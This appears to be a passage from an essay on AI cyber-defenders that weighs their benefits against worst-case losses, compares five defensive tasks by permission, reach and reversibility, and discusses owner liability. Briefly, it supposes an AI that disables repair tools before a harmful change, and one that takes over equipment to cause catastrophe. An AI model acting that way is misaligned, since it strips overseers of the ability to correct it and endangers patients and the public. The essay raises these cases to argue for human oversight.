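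Rollback works only while staff keep control of the repair tools. IBTimes UK's *Windows 11 Update Goes Rogue, Prompts Microsoft Emergency Response* (2025) describes an update that accidentally stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the Windows recovery environment. An AI with permission to deploy patches could deliberately disable the repair tools before making a harmful change.

### The cost of going without AI defenders

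Refusing to use AI defenders also leads to financial losses, and perhaps deaths when hospitals are under attack. Calif said finding the Java flaw took one hour and building the exploit took two more, with less than $200 spent on AI use. No mass attacks using the flaw were publicly confirmed, but a hospital that takes a week to respond to such flaws is taking a risk. AI can also stop attacks in progress. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped a bank prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, although the company has an interest in publicising such successes.

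These costs can justify accepting more risk. A defender is worth using if the yearly chance of its worst failure is below B/L, where B is its yearly benefit and L is the loss from that failure. For example, if a defender saved a hospital $1 million a year and its worst failure would cost $20 million, the hospital could accept a yearly chance of that failure below 5%.

If 100 hospitals use the same defender, the total benefit rises to $100 million. But if they all fail together, patients have nowhere else to go, and the loss might be three times as large for each hospital, or $6 billion in total. The tolerable chance of failure then falls to about 1.7%. A more widely used defender therefore needs stronger assurance, even when its benefits grow with its use.

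A defensive purpose can increase B, but it doesn't reduce L. B should also include only the benefit that a permission adds over the next best arrangement. If an AI that drafts repairs for a person to approve already saves $900,000 of the $1 million, letting it act alone adds $100,000. With the same $20 million at stake, the hospital should tolerate only a 0.5% chance of losing it. Similarly, the bank's staff could hold a suspicious payment themselves, so an AI that only alerted them might have prevented the same fraud.

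### Five defensive tasks compared

| Task | Permission needed | Reach of a mistake | Reversibility | Ease of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Read access to code | No machine directly, though a leaked finding helps attackers | Staff can discard a false report but can't recall a leak | High: run the input and watch for the failure |
| Writing patches | Permission to propose changes | Every user of the program, if its maintainers accept the patch | Easy before release, harder afterwards | Medium: tests find broken functions more easily than planted flaws |
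| Deploying patches | Administrator rights on each machine | A whole fleet | Usually good, but poor if machines won't start | Medium: a trial on a few machines reveals crashes but not hidden code |
| Isolating machines | The right to cut network connections | One PC, or every system that relies on a shared server | Staff can reconnect quickly, but can't undo delayed treatment | Low: there may be only minutes to decide |
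| Controlling a grid's protection systems | Authority to disconnect power lines and generators | A city or region | Power may return within hours, but injuries and wrecked equipment remain | Low: engineers can simulate faults but can't test most of them on a live grid |

All five tasks are defensive, and controlling grid protection is as purely defensive as any. Protective relays monitor power lines and open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit. A relay that fails to act can let equipment burn, while one that acts wrongly cuts off a line and shifts its load onto others. In August 2003, relays that disconnected heavily loaded lines helped to spread a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No person can approve a decision in a fraction of a second, so an AI would need very strong assurance before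 it was given direct control of relays.

An AI needs few permissions to write patches, but a maintainer who trusts it can pass its mistakes on to millions of machines. Deploying patches is risky even when their author is honest. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that hurried patching is one suspected cause of the November 2026 outages. It also reports that the director of national intelligence told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related.

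The assurance an AI system needs therefore depends on its permissions, its reach, how easily people can reverse its actions and how well they can check those actions beforehand. Calling a system defensive does not determine any of these. The same model may need little assurance to look for bugs and a great deal to isolate servers, and a good record at the first job does not by itself qualify it for the second. Operators can often reduce the assurance needed by changing the job. For example, an AI that proposes relay settings for engineers to simulate needs much less assurance than one that opens the breakers.

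Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a power company a reason to limit what its AI defender can control, because the company would have to pay even if it had bought the system for protection.
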